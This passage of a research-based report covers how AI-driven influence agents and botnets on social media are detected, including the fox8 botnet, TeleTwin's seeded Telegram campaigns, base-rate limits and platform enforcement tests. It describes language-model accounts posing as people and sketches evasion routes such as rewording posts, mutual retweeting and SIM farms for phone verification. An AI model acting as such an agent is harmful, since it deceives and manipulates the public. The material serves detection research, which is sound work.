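|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | The popular post and a rare one | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ana and Carla | The popular post only | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Ana looks half as similar to Carla as to Ben when all posts are weighted equally, but her similarity to Carla drops to almost zero when rare posts are weighted more.

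Finally, the program keeps only the strongest links. Any accounts still connected, directly or through others, form a suspicious group. Pacheco and colleagues applied this to tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war that Russian sources had targeted with disinformation. They ignored accounts with fewer than ten retweets and kept the top 0.5 percent of links. The remaining groups included one that spread posts supporting the White Helmets and another that spread attacks on them.

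A cutoff that keeps the most similar pairs of accounts will find some in any dataset, even one where nobody is coordinating. Pacheco and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the groups by hand. They also chose strict cutoffs, which reduced false alarms but missed more of the coordinated accounts.

The researchers ran other versions of the method on shared images, sequences of hashtags, the timing of posts and accounts that passed usernames among themselves. In three of these case studies, they could check the suspicious accounts' Botometer scores. In two, most of the suspicious accounts had scores typical of humans, so a search for individual bots would have missed them.

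The method can't show whether coordinated accounts are automated, fake or harmful. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found in one day's hashtags had 404 accounts, which all posted through an app made to campaign for stricter gun laws. The app tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were coordinated, but their owners may have been real people who had signed up to have these tweets sent.

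Many researchers have since extended the approach. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, cites methods that try to detect groups early and a study that tracked operations across several platforms before the 2024 US presidential election.

### The fox8 botnet

The fox8 network on Twitter was a rare chance to test existing detectors on language-model accounts that someone had released for their own purposes. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found it by searching for the phrase "as an ai language model", which often appeared in ChatGPT refusals that careless operators let their accounts post.

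The search returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Yang and Menczer checked a sample of 100 accounts by hand, and about three quarters seemed to belong to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. Some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer then collected all the accounts that linked to any of the three, 1,140 in total.

The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They used stolen selfies, mixed original posts with replies and retweets, and averaged 74 followers. Most were more than seven years old. They also followed one another, and any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had posted the same phrase.

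Botometer recognised almost none of these accounts. Its makers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and the accounts' profiles and activity looked human. Yang and Menczer write that even experts looking at the accounts one at a time could not easily tell they were automated.

Two detectors of AI-written text did little better at first. GPTZero, a commercial product, gave the tweets a near-zero probability of being AI-written, even when a tweet mentioned being an AI. OpenAI's own detector also gave low scores when the researchers joined each account's tweets into one long text. But when the researchers scored tweets separately and averaged the results for each account, the fox8 accounts tended to score higher than humans. On a set of 1,140 bots and 1,140 people, the best cutoff gave an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

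Yang and Menczer then tried the same cutoff on 1,986 ordinary Twitter accounts. It flagged 815 (41 percent), although the researchers believed that language-model bots were still rare. They examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the false alarms came from people who had posted only one or two very short tweets. The detector gave "thank you" and "amen" more than 60 points out of 100, above the cutoff of 52.7.

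Yang and Menczer concluded that coordination would reveal the botnet even though its text and profiles did not. The shared websites are weak evidence for this because the researchers used them to select the accounts. The dense following among the accounts and their frequent replies are better evidence, since they played no part in the selection. But nobody showed that a coordination detector would have found fox8 among millions of other accounts without the initial clue. Yang and Menczer suspect that fox8 is "the tip of the iceberg", because other operators may be more careful.

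### Recognising AI-written text

Software can recognise AI-written posts far more reliably when its developers have examples from the same source. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025, *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*) had nine open models write one-sentence replies in the style of real users on X, Bluesky and Reddit. For each model, they trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and AI replies, then tested it on unseen replies. In the standard set-up, the classifiers' accuracy never fell below 85 percent. When they adjusted the models to sound more human, accuracy was still 70 to 80 percent.

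Emotional tone was the most consistent difference between the models' replies and people's. The level of toxicity in a reply was one of the most useful clues on all three platforms, and the models also expressed affection and optimism differently from people. Replies that sounded more human tended to stray further from what the real user had said. This could be a problem for an operator whose accounts must deliver a particular message, though Pagan and colleagues didn't test propaganda.

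These figures come from favourable conditions. Half of the replies were AI-written, and the classifier had been trained on thousands of examples from the same model it had to detect. Eight of the nine models were small. The larger one sounded no more human, but it was also well behind the best models of late 2026. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) found that detectors identified AI-written posts with up to 99 percent accuracy under ideal research conditions and did much worse under realistic ones.

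Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show whether an account is an influence agent. A person may use a chatbot to translate or edit their own opinion, a paid propagandist can write every word by hand, and the hybrid accounts described earlier mix human and machine work.

### What human readers notice

In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) tested whether people could spot language-model accounts while talking to them. They put 36 people and 30 bots on a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. Each bot ran on GPT-4, Llama 2 or Claude and played one of ten personas. The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* describes three four-day rounds of political discussion, after which participants judged which accounts were bots. Participants knew that bots were present, but they were right only 42 percent of the time, compared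 with 50 percent for a coin toss. A bot's persona affected their judgements much more than its model did.

A follow-up, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), tested people who only read the discussions. Its 1,095 participants read two threads from the earlier experiment, with five replies in each. They also correctly identified whether an author was a human or a bot 42 percent of the time. Replies they believed were from bots made them less comfortable, whether or not that belief was correct.

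Both results probably understate how well people can spot bots. In the original experiment, the researchers also gave the human participants personas, written in the same way as the bots' instructions. Readers therefore had to tell a bot playing a part from a person playing a part, which is likely harder than telling a bot from someone speaking for themselves. The follow-up reused the same posts, so it has the same problem.

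In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 participants a real Reddit discussion beside an AI-written one on the same topic and asked which was human. Participants chose correctly 61 percent of the time overall, 66 percent when GPT-4o wrote the AI version and 56 percent when Llama 3 70B did. Longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge.

The participants who did best most often mentioned tone. They noticed a lack of sarcasm and humour, and writing that was too formal, too polite or too ready to agree. Pagan and colleagues' software relied on similar differences and was right more often than the participants, so people seem to overlook much of the evidence. In Dawkins and colleagues' study, 250 readers judged single tweets and were right only 54 percent of the time on the harder texts.

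All of these human tests used models released in 2024 or earlier. Every participant also knew that some of the text came from AI, a warning ordinary users don't get. On r/changemyview, the Zurich researchers' accounts posted for four months without anyone exposing them.

Politics can also distort people's judgement of which accounts are bots. Hays and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to call an account a bot if it disagreed with them. If platforms acted on user reports alone, accounts that express unpopular opinions could therefore attract false reports. The same bias can enter a classifier's training data, because people labelled most of the accounts in the standard datasets.

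### Tests with planted accounts

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by creating the accounts themselves. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) trains single-account classifiers on TwiBot-22, a dataset of Twitter accounts, and tests them on four simulated networks of language-model bots. Because the classifiers never train on these networks, they can't do well just by learning the quirks of one dataset. Other teams are rebuilding the classifiers. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), for example, combines the meaning of an account's posts with its behaviour and with signs of AI writing.

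A simulated bot may still behave unlike a real one. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, October 2026) added invented campaigns to real data. The real data were 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts. The channels covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Iran and Israel from March to August 2025.

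Each campaign consisted of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. A language model wrote each channel's posts in the style of a real channel. Some were ordinary posts about the day's news, and others promoted an invented story. The researchers added these channels to their own copy of the data and published nothing on Telegram. They tested 20 kinds of campaign and generated each kind three times.

The detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting each worked very well when a campaign left that trace, but otherwise did about as well as guessing. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better, because it could match a message with a paraphrase or a Russian translation. When a campaign pushed its story often, this detector ranked nearly every one of its channels above the ordinary channels.

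Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The meaning-based detector scored 0.94 and 0.87 on the two quietest campaigns, but even at 0.94, about 12 out of 195 ordinary channels rank above a typical campaign channel. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one campaign channel on average in the easier case and usually none in the harder one.

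### Who gets flagged by mistake

An analyst could catch more of a quiet campaign by lowering the detector's cutoff. But at a cutoff low enough to find 80 percent of the harder campaign's channels, the detector also flagged about 17 percent of ordinary channels, and these false alarms were more common for some political groups than others.

| Ordinary channels | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
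| Aggregators of public intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

The pattern depends on the detector. A detector that compared wording instead of meaning flagged 62.5 percent of the Israeli channels during the war between Iran and Israel, and 8 percent of the Palestinian or Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so these percentages are rough. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the errors to how similar a group's channels are. Channels that repeat the same news agencies or echo the same government resemble one another even without a hidden campaign.

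A platform that removed channels on this evidence alone would silence some communities far more than others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend that anyone who uses such a detector check its errors group by group and have a person review each case.

### Inside the simulated Telegram

TeleTwin also includes a simulation in which a language model plays 100 of the channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis fitted it to data from March to May and tested it on the following three months. The simulation followed the daily volume of posts about the conflict fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the better of two simple statistical models. On the first day of the war, posts about the conflict roughly doubled in the simulation, while in reality they increased more than tenfold.

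When the researchers ran campaigns inside this simulation, every detector failed. The meaning-based detector's AUC fell to about 0.6, even for a type of campaign it had identified perfectly in the real data. To catch 80 percent of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones. This happened mainly because the ordinary simulated channels were too alike. By the detector's own measure, they resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did. The campaign channels also behaved somewhat differently in the two settings. Nasim and Fay's simulated users converged too readily as well, so testing detectors inside such simulations can be badly misleading.

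When ordinary channels in the simulation could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them began to repeat its story in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these too. A successful campaign's accounts may therefore be harder to tell apart from those of the people it has persuaded. The simulated channels probably copied one another more than real ones would, so this needs testing with real users.

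### How far the TeleTwin results carry over

The results from real data are the better guide, but they apply most directly to Telegram channels that post many times a day in English or Russian. An influence agent on X that mainly follows people and replies to them may post too little to be detected by comparing the meaning of its posts, but its follows and replies offer clues that Telegram channels don't.

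The test was probably too easy in other ways. The 10 fake channels were mixed with 195 real ones, so they made up about 5 percent of the total, far more than a single campaign would on a large platform. The fake channels had only two weeks of history, they didn't react to being detected, and no human operators helped run them.

The simulation may have been too hard a test in one respect, because the detectors looked only for coordination. Antonakaki and Ioannidis trained a classifier that told the simulation's posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96, so a detector that also examined writing style might have found more of the quiet campaigns. That advantage depends on most genuine users writing their own posts. As more people write with AI, ordinary posts could become more alike in style and content, and real platforms could come to resemble the simulation in which every detector failed.

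## What reliable detection would require

Influence agents are probably a small minority of the accounts on any large platform. A detector must therefore wrongly flag only a tiny fraction of genuine users, because even a low error rate across so many accounts produces a great many false alarms.

### The arithmetic of rare accounts

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, and 5,000 of them are influence agents. A detector catches 95 percent of the agents and wrongly flags 2 percent of the genuine accounts. It flags 4,750 agents and 19,900 genuine users, so its precision is 4,750 ÷ 24,650, or 19 percent.

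The general rule is

flagged agents ÷ flagged genuine users = (agents ÷ genuine users) × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

Even if the detector caught every agent, its precision would rise only to 20 percent. To reach 90 percent, it would have to flag no more than one genuine user for every nine agents, or about 530 genuine users in all. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.05 percent.

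The table shows how the original detector would perform if agents were more or less common.

| Agents among 1,000,000 accounts | Agents flagged | Genuine users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 19,000 | 71% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 19,900 | 19% |
| 500 | 475 | 19,990 | 2% |

Many published tests resemble the top row, with about as many bots as people. The AUC doesn't reveal the problem because, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out, measures of that kind don't depend on how rare the target is, whereas precision does.

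Security researchers have known about this problem since 2000, when Stefan Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to software that detects network intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers in the field still have no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. A platform also can't assume that its general detector of abusive accounts will find a rarer kind. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) makes this objection to looking for child sex offenders with a classifier built for a platform where about 5 percent of accounts are abusive, because such offenders are far less common.

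Nobody knows how many influence agents there are, and detectors are a poor way to find out. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) describes a circular problem in which researchers who expect more bots choose a lower cutoff and therefore find more. Correcting the count for the detector's errors helps only if its error rates are known very accurately. In the example, the detector flags 24,650 accounts. If its true false-positive rate were 2.4 percent instead of 2 percent, the same number of flags would imply about 700 agents instead of 5,000.

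### What a flag can justify

If the platform automatically suspended every account the detector flagged, it would suspend four genuine users for each influence agent. A flag from this detector justifies a closer look at an account, but not a penalty.

Human review is feasible at this scale. At ten minutes per account, checking all 24,650 would take one person about 4,100 hours, or roughly two years of work. But in earlier experiments, people who judged accounts by their text often did no better than guessing. If reviewers correctly identified 60 percent of the agents and 60 percent of the genuine users, they would label 2,850 agents and 7,960 genuine users as agents, and precision would rise only to 26 percent.

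Reviewers need information that the detector didn't use. Suppose that 80 percent of agents, but only 2 percent of wrongly flagged users, signed up from a device that also controls other accounts in the same campaign. If reviewers keep only the flagged accounts that signed up from such a device, 3,800 agents and 398 genuine users remain, a precision of 91 percent. But the platform then catches 76 percent of agents instead of 95 percent.

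Adding a second detector works only if it doesn't wrongly flag the same people as the first. If the first looks for frequent reposting and the second for repeated slogans, an enthusiastic campaigner could easily trigger both, so the second would remove fewer false alarms than an independent check would.

### Deciding what to look for

Being automated, being coordinated, being deceptive and being influential are separate properties, and a detector built for one can easily miss the others.

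| Account | Automated | Coordinated | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weather service that posts forecasts | Yes | No | No |
| Supporters who post through a campaign's app | Partly | Yes | No |
| A propagandist who writes under five invented names | No | Yes | Yes |
| An influence agent posing as a neighbour | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |

Influence is missing from the table because it depends on an account's readers as well as the account. Suppose a campaign has 100 agents, of which 95 loud ones reach 1,000 people each and five quiet ones reach 100,000 each. A detector that finds all the loud accounts has a recall of 95 percent, but those accounts provide only 16 percent of the campaign's reach. Exposure was also concentrated in Eady and colleagues' study, where a tiny share of the Russian accounts supplied most of the posts that people received.

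A platform should therefore also measure recall by exposure, meaning the share of agents' posts in people's feeds that came from agents it caught. Even then, a post that reached committed supporters would count as much as one that reached people close to changing sides.

### Finding bots by whom they retweet

Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, tried to identify bots and measure their impact. They collected tweets about six subjects, including the 2016 American presidential debates, a Hungarian election and the Black Lives Matter protests, and had people label about 300 active accounts for each subject. Both bots and humans mostly retweeted humans.

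The researchers turned this pattern into a detector that uses only the record of who retweeted whom. It gives each retweet a cost that depends on how the two accounts are labelled:

- 0.44 if a bot retweets a human
- 0.61 if a human retweets a human
- 0.83 if a bot retweets a bot
- 1 if a human retweets a bot

The program searches for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty. It gives a retweet more weight when a very active account retweets a very popular one.

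Suppose Ana's retweets of humans have a total weight of 10 and nobody retweets her. The penalty is 4.4 for labelling her a bot and 6.1 for labelling her human, so the program labels her a bot. If humans also retweet her, with a total weight of 5, the penalties become 9.4 and 9.15, and the program labels her human. The labels of the accounts around her affect these penalties, so the program has to label everyone at once. Checking every combination would be impossible, but the four penalties were chosen to make the task a "minimum cut" problem, for which fast methods already exist. These methods find the lowest-penalty way to divide a network in two.

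Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues compared their detector with BotOrNot, the earlier name for Botometer. Theirs had the higher AUC for five of the six subjects, ranging from 0.83 to 0.91. It found more than 60 percent of the bots at a false-positive rate near 5 percent, while BotOrNot found less than 20 percent. At those rates, on a platform where 0.5 percent of accounts are bots, only about 6 percent of the accounts their detector flagged would be bots.

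The test may also have favoured the method. The labellers were told to look for bots that retweeted much more than they wrote, which is close to the pattern the program detects. The researchers also added 1,000 to 2,000 verified users for each subject and counted them all as human. Well-known people tend to get many retweets, which makes them easy for this program to classify as human.

An influence agent could evade detection by writing its own posts and getting other agents to retweet them. One proposed countermeasure is to treat copied text as a hidden retweet, but a language model can reword the message each time. The fox8 bots also replied to one another far more than expected by chance, so the assumption that bots mostly ignore other bots doesn't hold for every campaign.

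### Estimating opinion with and without the bots

To measure the bots' effect, the researchers used Hunter and Zaman's model, in which accounts that post more often have more influence. They calculated everyone's final opinion with and without the bots in the network, and took the change in the average as the bots' effect. This measure extends harmonic influence centrality from one account to a group.

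| | Bots found | Share of users | Calculated effect on average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential debate | 396 | 0.5% | From 0.58 to 0.43, away from Trump |
| Brexit | 5,854 | 5.6% | Almost none |
| Gilets Jaunes | 4,874 | 12% | A large shift towards the protesters |

Counting bots is a poor way to measure influence in this model, because the smallest group of bots had a large effect while a group almost 15 times as big had hardly any. In the debate network, the bots moved opinion against Trump although 260 of them supported him and 136 opposed him. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues attribute this to how often the bots posted, since the typical anti-Trump bot had tweeted 475 times and the typical pro-Trump bot 318.

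They checked their explanation by giving every user the same posting rate. The bots then moved the average slightly towards Trump, from 0.23 to 0.25. This supports their explanation, but changing that one assumption also reversed the bots' effect and lowered the average without bots from 0.58 to 0.23, so the answer depends heavily on the model. Both versions may be far from the truth on a platform with a ranked feed.

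The model reproduced some features of the real data. The opinions it calculated had a correlation of 0.78 with those in people's tweets in the Brexit and Gilets Jaunes networks, but the correlation was only 0.43 in the debate network. People tend to follow accounts they already agree with, which would produce a correlation even if nobody influenced anyone. The researchers had no network without bots to compare with their calculation.

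Detection errors also affect the estimate of influence. If some of the 4,874 supposed bots in the Gilets Jaunes network were protesters who retweeted a lot, the calculation treated their influence on their own followers as manipulation.

### Four kinds of data and who holds them

Retweets are convenient to study because they are public, but a dated history of an influence agent's follows and unfollows would reveal more about what it does. Its follows show whom it is targeting. A list of the accounts it follows now would miss most of this activity, because an agent may soon unfollow accounts that don't respond, as Mønsted and colleagues' bots did.

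Records of which posts each user was shown reveal whether anyone could have been influenced. Tracking stances over several months could expose an account that gains followers by agreeing with them and then argues the opposite, as in the pacing-and-leading experiment. This tracking is also needed to see whether its followers' views changed. Sign-up and device records can link accounts that share a phone, payment card or internet address, even if each has its own writing style.

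| Data | Platforms | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Follows and unfollows | Can record each one with its date | Can compare repeated copies of public lists |
| Who was shown what | Can record every feed | Have only volunteers' feeds and their own test accounts |
| Changes in stance | Have old posts, but not private opinions | Have public posts they saved, and surveys |
| Sign-up and device records | Yes | No |

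Regulators don't routinely hold any of these. The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission investigate platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, about a tenth of its population. The Commission can request information from these platforms, which must also explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission added Reddit to its list of these platforms in August 2026.

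### What researchers could get in 2026

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to obtain data. Article 40(12) covers public data, which most platforms provide through research interfaces that let approved researchers search posts and download information about them. Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives exposure logs and moderation records as examples.

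Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how much public data Meta's and TikTok's research interfaces leave out. They ran one test account on Instagram during the 2024 American election and another on TikTok during the 2025 German election, and recorded everything the platforms sent to those accounts, more than 4,000 posts. They then looked for the same posts in the research interfaces.

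*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that about half of the Instagram posts were missing because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. This is a serious gap for detection because influence agents often have small audiences, as the fox8 bots did. On TikTok, between 17.7 and 23.3 percent of posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. Many of the inaccessible posts had broken the platform's rules, so they probably included a disproportionate share of the ones researchers most needed.

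The interfaces also left out much of the information attached to each post. TikTok's provided 32 of the 186 items that the platform sent to a user's browser, and Meta's provided 100 of 236 for one Instagram post. The missing items included labels for AI-made content and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach. Meta and TikTok have changed their rules several times since these tests, so the figures may now be different.

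X has been harder to study. It rejected about three quarters of the researchers who applied, while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to a conference report on Snurblog, the blog of the media researcher Axel Bruns. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to offer free access to public data and to stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping (collecting posts automatically from the site). X has until January 2027, six months, to carry this out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient. Bekavac and Palmieri write that X could still block scraping by technical means.

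Progress on non-public data has been slower. Researchers apply to a national regulator, usually the one in Ireland, where most of the large platforms have their European headquarters. The rules allow requests for relationship networks and for records of what people were shown and how they responded, according to VBB's *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025). These data would cover much of what a study of influence agents needs. The regulator must consider privacy, trade secrets and the platform's security, which will probably make device records the hardest to obtain.

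In a September 2025 survey by the Irish regulator, 103 researchers planned to apply for data access within a year and expected to make 602 requests between them (MHC, *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*). Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In mid-September they had not approved any (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

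Approved projects must concern risks to the EU, and researchers must apply separately for each platform. A team that wanted to follow an AI swarm across X, Instagram and TikTok would need three approvals, and one refusal could leave a gap in the evidence.

### Telling a movement from a campaign

Members of a genuine protest movement often behave like a network of influence agents. They post the same slogans at the same time, follow one another, and retweet their leaders far more than they are retweeted themselves. Some create new accounts when the protests begin. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues got their worst result, an AUC of 0.67, on tweets about Black Lives Matter in 2015. They did much better on the same movement in 2016, so genuine movements can cause severe detection errors but don't always.

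A low overall false-positive rate doesn't prevent this. In the example with 1,000,000 accounts, a detector with 90 percent precision can flag about 530 genuine users. If it wrongly flagged a tenth of a protest movement with 5,000 members, that would be 500 people, and it could still meet the target if it made almost no other mistakes. A platform that relied on the overall figure would not notice that it was about to suspend a tenth of the movement.

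Several kinds of evidence could help tell the two apart:

- **History.** Supporters of a movement usually have unrelated interests, friends and habits from before it began. Agents are more likely to have thin histories, or histories that changed abruptly when someone sold the account.
- **Control.** Activists normally use their own phones and log in from different places. Dozens of supposedly unconnected people who share devices or payment details are more suspicious.
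- **Response to instructions.** Some members of a real movement ignore its organisers, argue with them or lose interest. Accounts under one operator can all change subject within hours, including accounts with no visible link to one another.
- **Openness.** A movement's organisers often publish their requests, and supporters may readily admit that they are following them. An influence operation depends on hiding the connection.

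None of these is conclusive alone. Activists may share an office connection, and people who live under repressive governments have good reasons to hide who they are. An operator can also buy old accounts. Evidence about control is the most direct, but outside researchers can't see it, so they must rely largely on what the platform tells them.

Influence agents can also join a real movement. If a platform finds 50 agents among 5,000 protesters, it has grounds to remove the 50, but their presence is not evidence that the other 4,950 are insincere.

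### Finding out how many agents a detector misses

A platform can estimate precision by thoroughly investigating a random sample of flagged accounts. Recall is much harder to measure. In the example, the detector misses 250 agents among the 975,350 accounts it didn't flag. Investigators would have to examine about 3,900 of those accounts, on average, to find one agent.

Seeded test accounts avoid this problem. The platform, or an outside team with its permission, creates agents and counts how many the detector catches. The detector's operators shouldn't know which accounts these are or how they behave. To avoid deceiving users, the agents could interact only with volunteers or other test accounts, though this would make them less realistic. The result also applies only to strategies the testers thought of.

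Records of campaigns that platforms have removed show what real operators do. Twitter's published lists of Russian accounts made Eady and colleagues' study possible. A useful archive would include the accounts' posts, follows and dates, the evidence that linked them, and a sample of genuine users from the same conversations. Researchers should then test detectors on campaigns they weren't trained on, preferably later ones.

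Such an archive would contain only campaigns that someone caught, so a detector trained on it could keep missing the kinds that have gone undetected. Seeded accounts can imitate methods that investigators have never caught. Evaluators should test detectors on both, along with genuine movements, and report error rates for each political and language group.

### Measuring exposure and opinion together

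A platform that finds an agent still won't know whether the agent changed anyone's mind. It could find out with a holdout experiment, hiding the suspected accounts' posts from a randomly chosen group of users and leaving other users' feeds unchanged. It would survey both groups before and after the experiment, and record which posts each person saw.

The platform would also need to record which hidden posts the first group would have seen. Researchers could then compare people who saw the campaign with similar people who would have seen it if the posts had not been hidden. Without those records, they would have to include everyone the campaign never reached, and averaging over all those people could hide the effect.

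Studies need large samples because the likely effects are small. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, a study needs about 1,100 people in each group to detect a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, the size Gauthier and colleagues found for X's algorithmic feed. It needs about 13,600 in each group to detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, the size found after eight weeks of covert chatbot arguments. If a campaign reached only a fifth as many people, with the same effect on each, the average shift would also fall to a fifth and the study would need about 340,000 in each group.

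Hiding the posts from randomly chosen users could also miss influence that spreads from person to person. If Ana sees the posts and repeats the argument to Ben, who can't see them, both may change their minds, and comparing them would show no effect. The platform could instead hide the posts from whole communities that have few links to one another. This would test the network models' central claim that most of an agent's effect comes through people it never contacted, but it would require many communities.

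Leaving suspected propaganda in some people's feeds is easier to justify while investigators are still deciding whether it is propaganda, because many of the suspected accounts may belong to genuine users. It is hard to defend once the platform is sure.

Article 40 lets researchers request data but not change anyone's feed. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that platforms constantly run experiments without publishing them. According to Bruns, researchers have asked for the data from those experiments. Some of the experiments may have changed how often people saw particular accounts, but they would be of limited use unless someone had also asked those people what they thought.

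Outsiders could run a small holdout experiment with the Bluesky feeds that Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose, by hiding suspected accounts from a random half of the volunteers. The result might not apply to users of X or Instagram, because volunteers who choose an experimental feed may be unusually interested in how social media works, and an influence operation may not target them.

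## Platform rules, laws and tests of enforcement

Most large platforms restrict automated accounts, and researchers have tested enforcement by deliberately breaking the rules. Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Bot Policies*, compared the rules of eight platforms and then tried to run a harmless bot on each. They opened the accounts by hand, which took a few hours. A program then logged in through an ordinary web browser, clicked the buttons a person would click and published a post, usually just the word "test".

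| Platform | Rule in mid-2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| X | Bots allowed, but not if they operate through the website | Posted without difficulty |
| Mastodon | Bots must identify themselves and their owner | Posted without doing either |
| Reddit | Mostly left to each forum | Posted in a private forum, breaking no rule |
| LinkedIn | Bots banned | Posted without difficulty |
| TikTok | Bots banned | Posted after repeated CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop software) |
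| Facebook | Meta may restrict or disable scripted accounts | Three suspensions, then success |
| Instagram | Same as Facebook | Three suspensions, then success |
| Threads | Same as Facebook | Lost access with each Instagram suspension, then passed a phone check |

Meta, which owns the last three platforms, was the only company to suspend any of the bots. The researchers suspect that many logins in a row triggered the suspensions, a pattern an operator could easily avoid. They kept checking until the end of July 2024, and no platform removed or flagged any of the published posts.

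The bots followed nobody and replied to nobody, so they gave the platforms very little to detect, but an influence agent has to approach hundreds of strangers. The test shows that an automated account is easy to get running, but not how long a busy one would last.

### Buying fake engagement

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports a larger test that used accounts already for sale. It is the latest in a series of experiments by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia. In autumn 2025 the researchers published 126 posts from 28 fake accounts and paid commercial vendors to promote the posts. For €252 they received about 100,000 fake likes, comments, shares and views from 30,011 accounts.

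| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement remaining after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |

The platforms removed an average of 50 percent of the accounts, up from 13 percent in 2024. The 50 percent average weights all seven platforms equally, including the Russian network VKontakte. Without VKontakte, the average was 43 percent.

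Platforms often removed accounts without removing the engagement they had supplied. Bluesky, for example, deleted more than half of the accounts but left all of their engagement in place. When the researchers reported a sample of the accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed 2.5 percent. TikTok removed the activity on the posts that the researchers showed it but left similar activity on the other posts.

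Most of these accounts were crude bots that deliver likes in bulk, so their removal rates may not apply to influence agents. In the same study, Cyabra, a company that investigates fake accounts, describes newer ones that write relevant comments beneath posts by journalists and influencers. These accounts reach the audiences of those posts, so they don't need people to follow them back. An experiment that buys likes can't measure how many of these newer accounts the platforms catch.

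Operators can also use advertisements to reach users who haven't followed their accounts back. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake accounts that were ready to run advertisements on Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube, and created one on X. Advertisements costing €130 brought 206,234 views but only 200 likes, or about one like per thousand views. An operator can therefore reach many people cheaply, but there is little evidence that the viewers were interested.

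### What an account costs

Platforms usually send a code to a phone number before they let someone open an account. Vendors get around this with "SIM farms", large banks of SIM cards that receive the codes for customers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks these vendors' prices. In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules.

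The codes don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 percent with another. At $0.26 a code and a 21 percent success rate, a buyer who also paid for the failures would spend about $1,240 on 1,000 accounts, which is still cheap for a government. Keeping the accounts open may be harder. IntelEye said it had bought 10,000, but only about a tenth of them worked.

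Strict rules in one country do little to protect its people from accounts registered elsewhere. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election, and most readers won't notice. On WhatsApp and Telegram, people can see an account's phone number, so operators have more reason to buy local numbers. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15 percent for WhatsApp and 12 percent for Telegram, but researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, the first in Europe, but foreign operators can still buy from farms in other countries.

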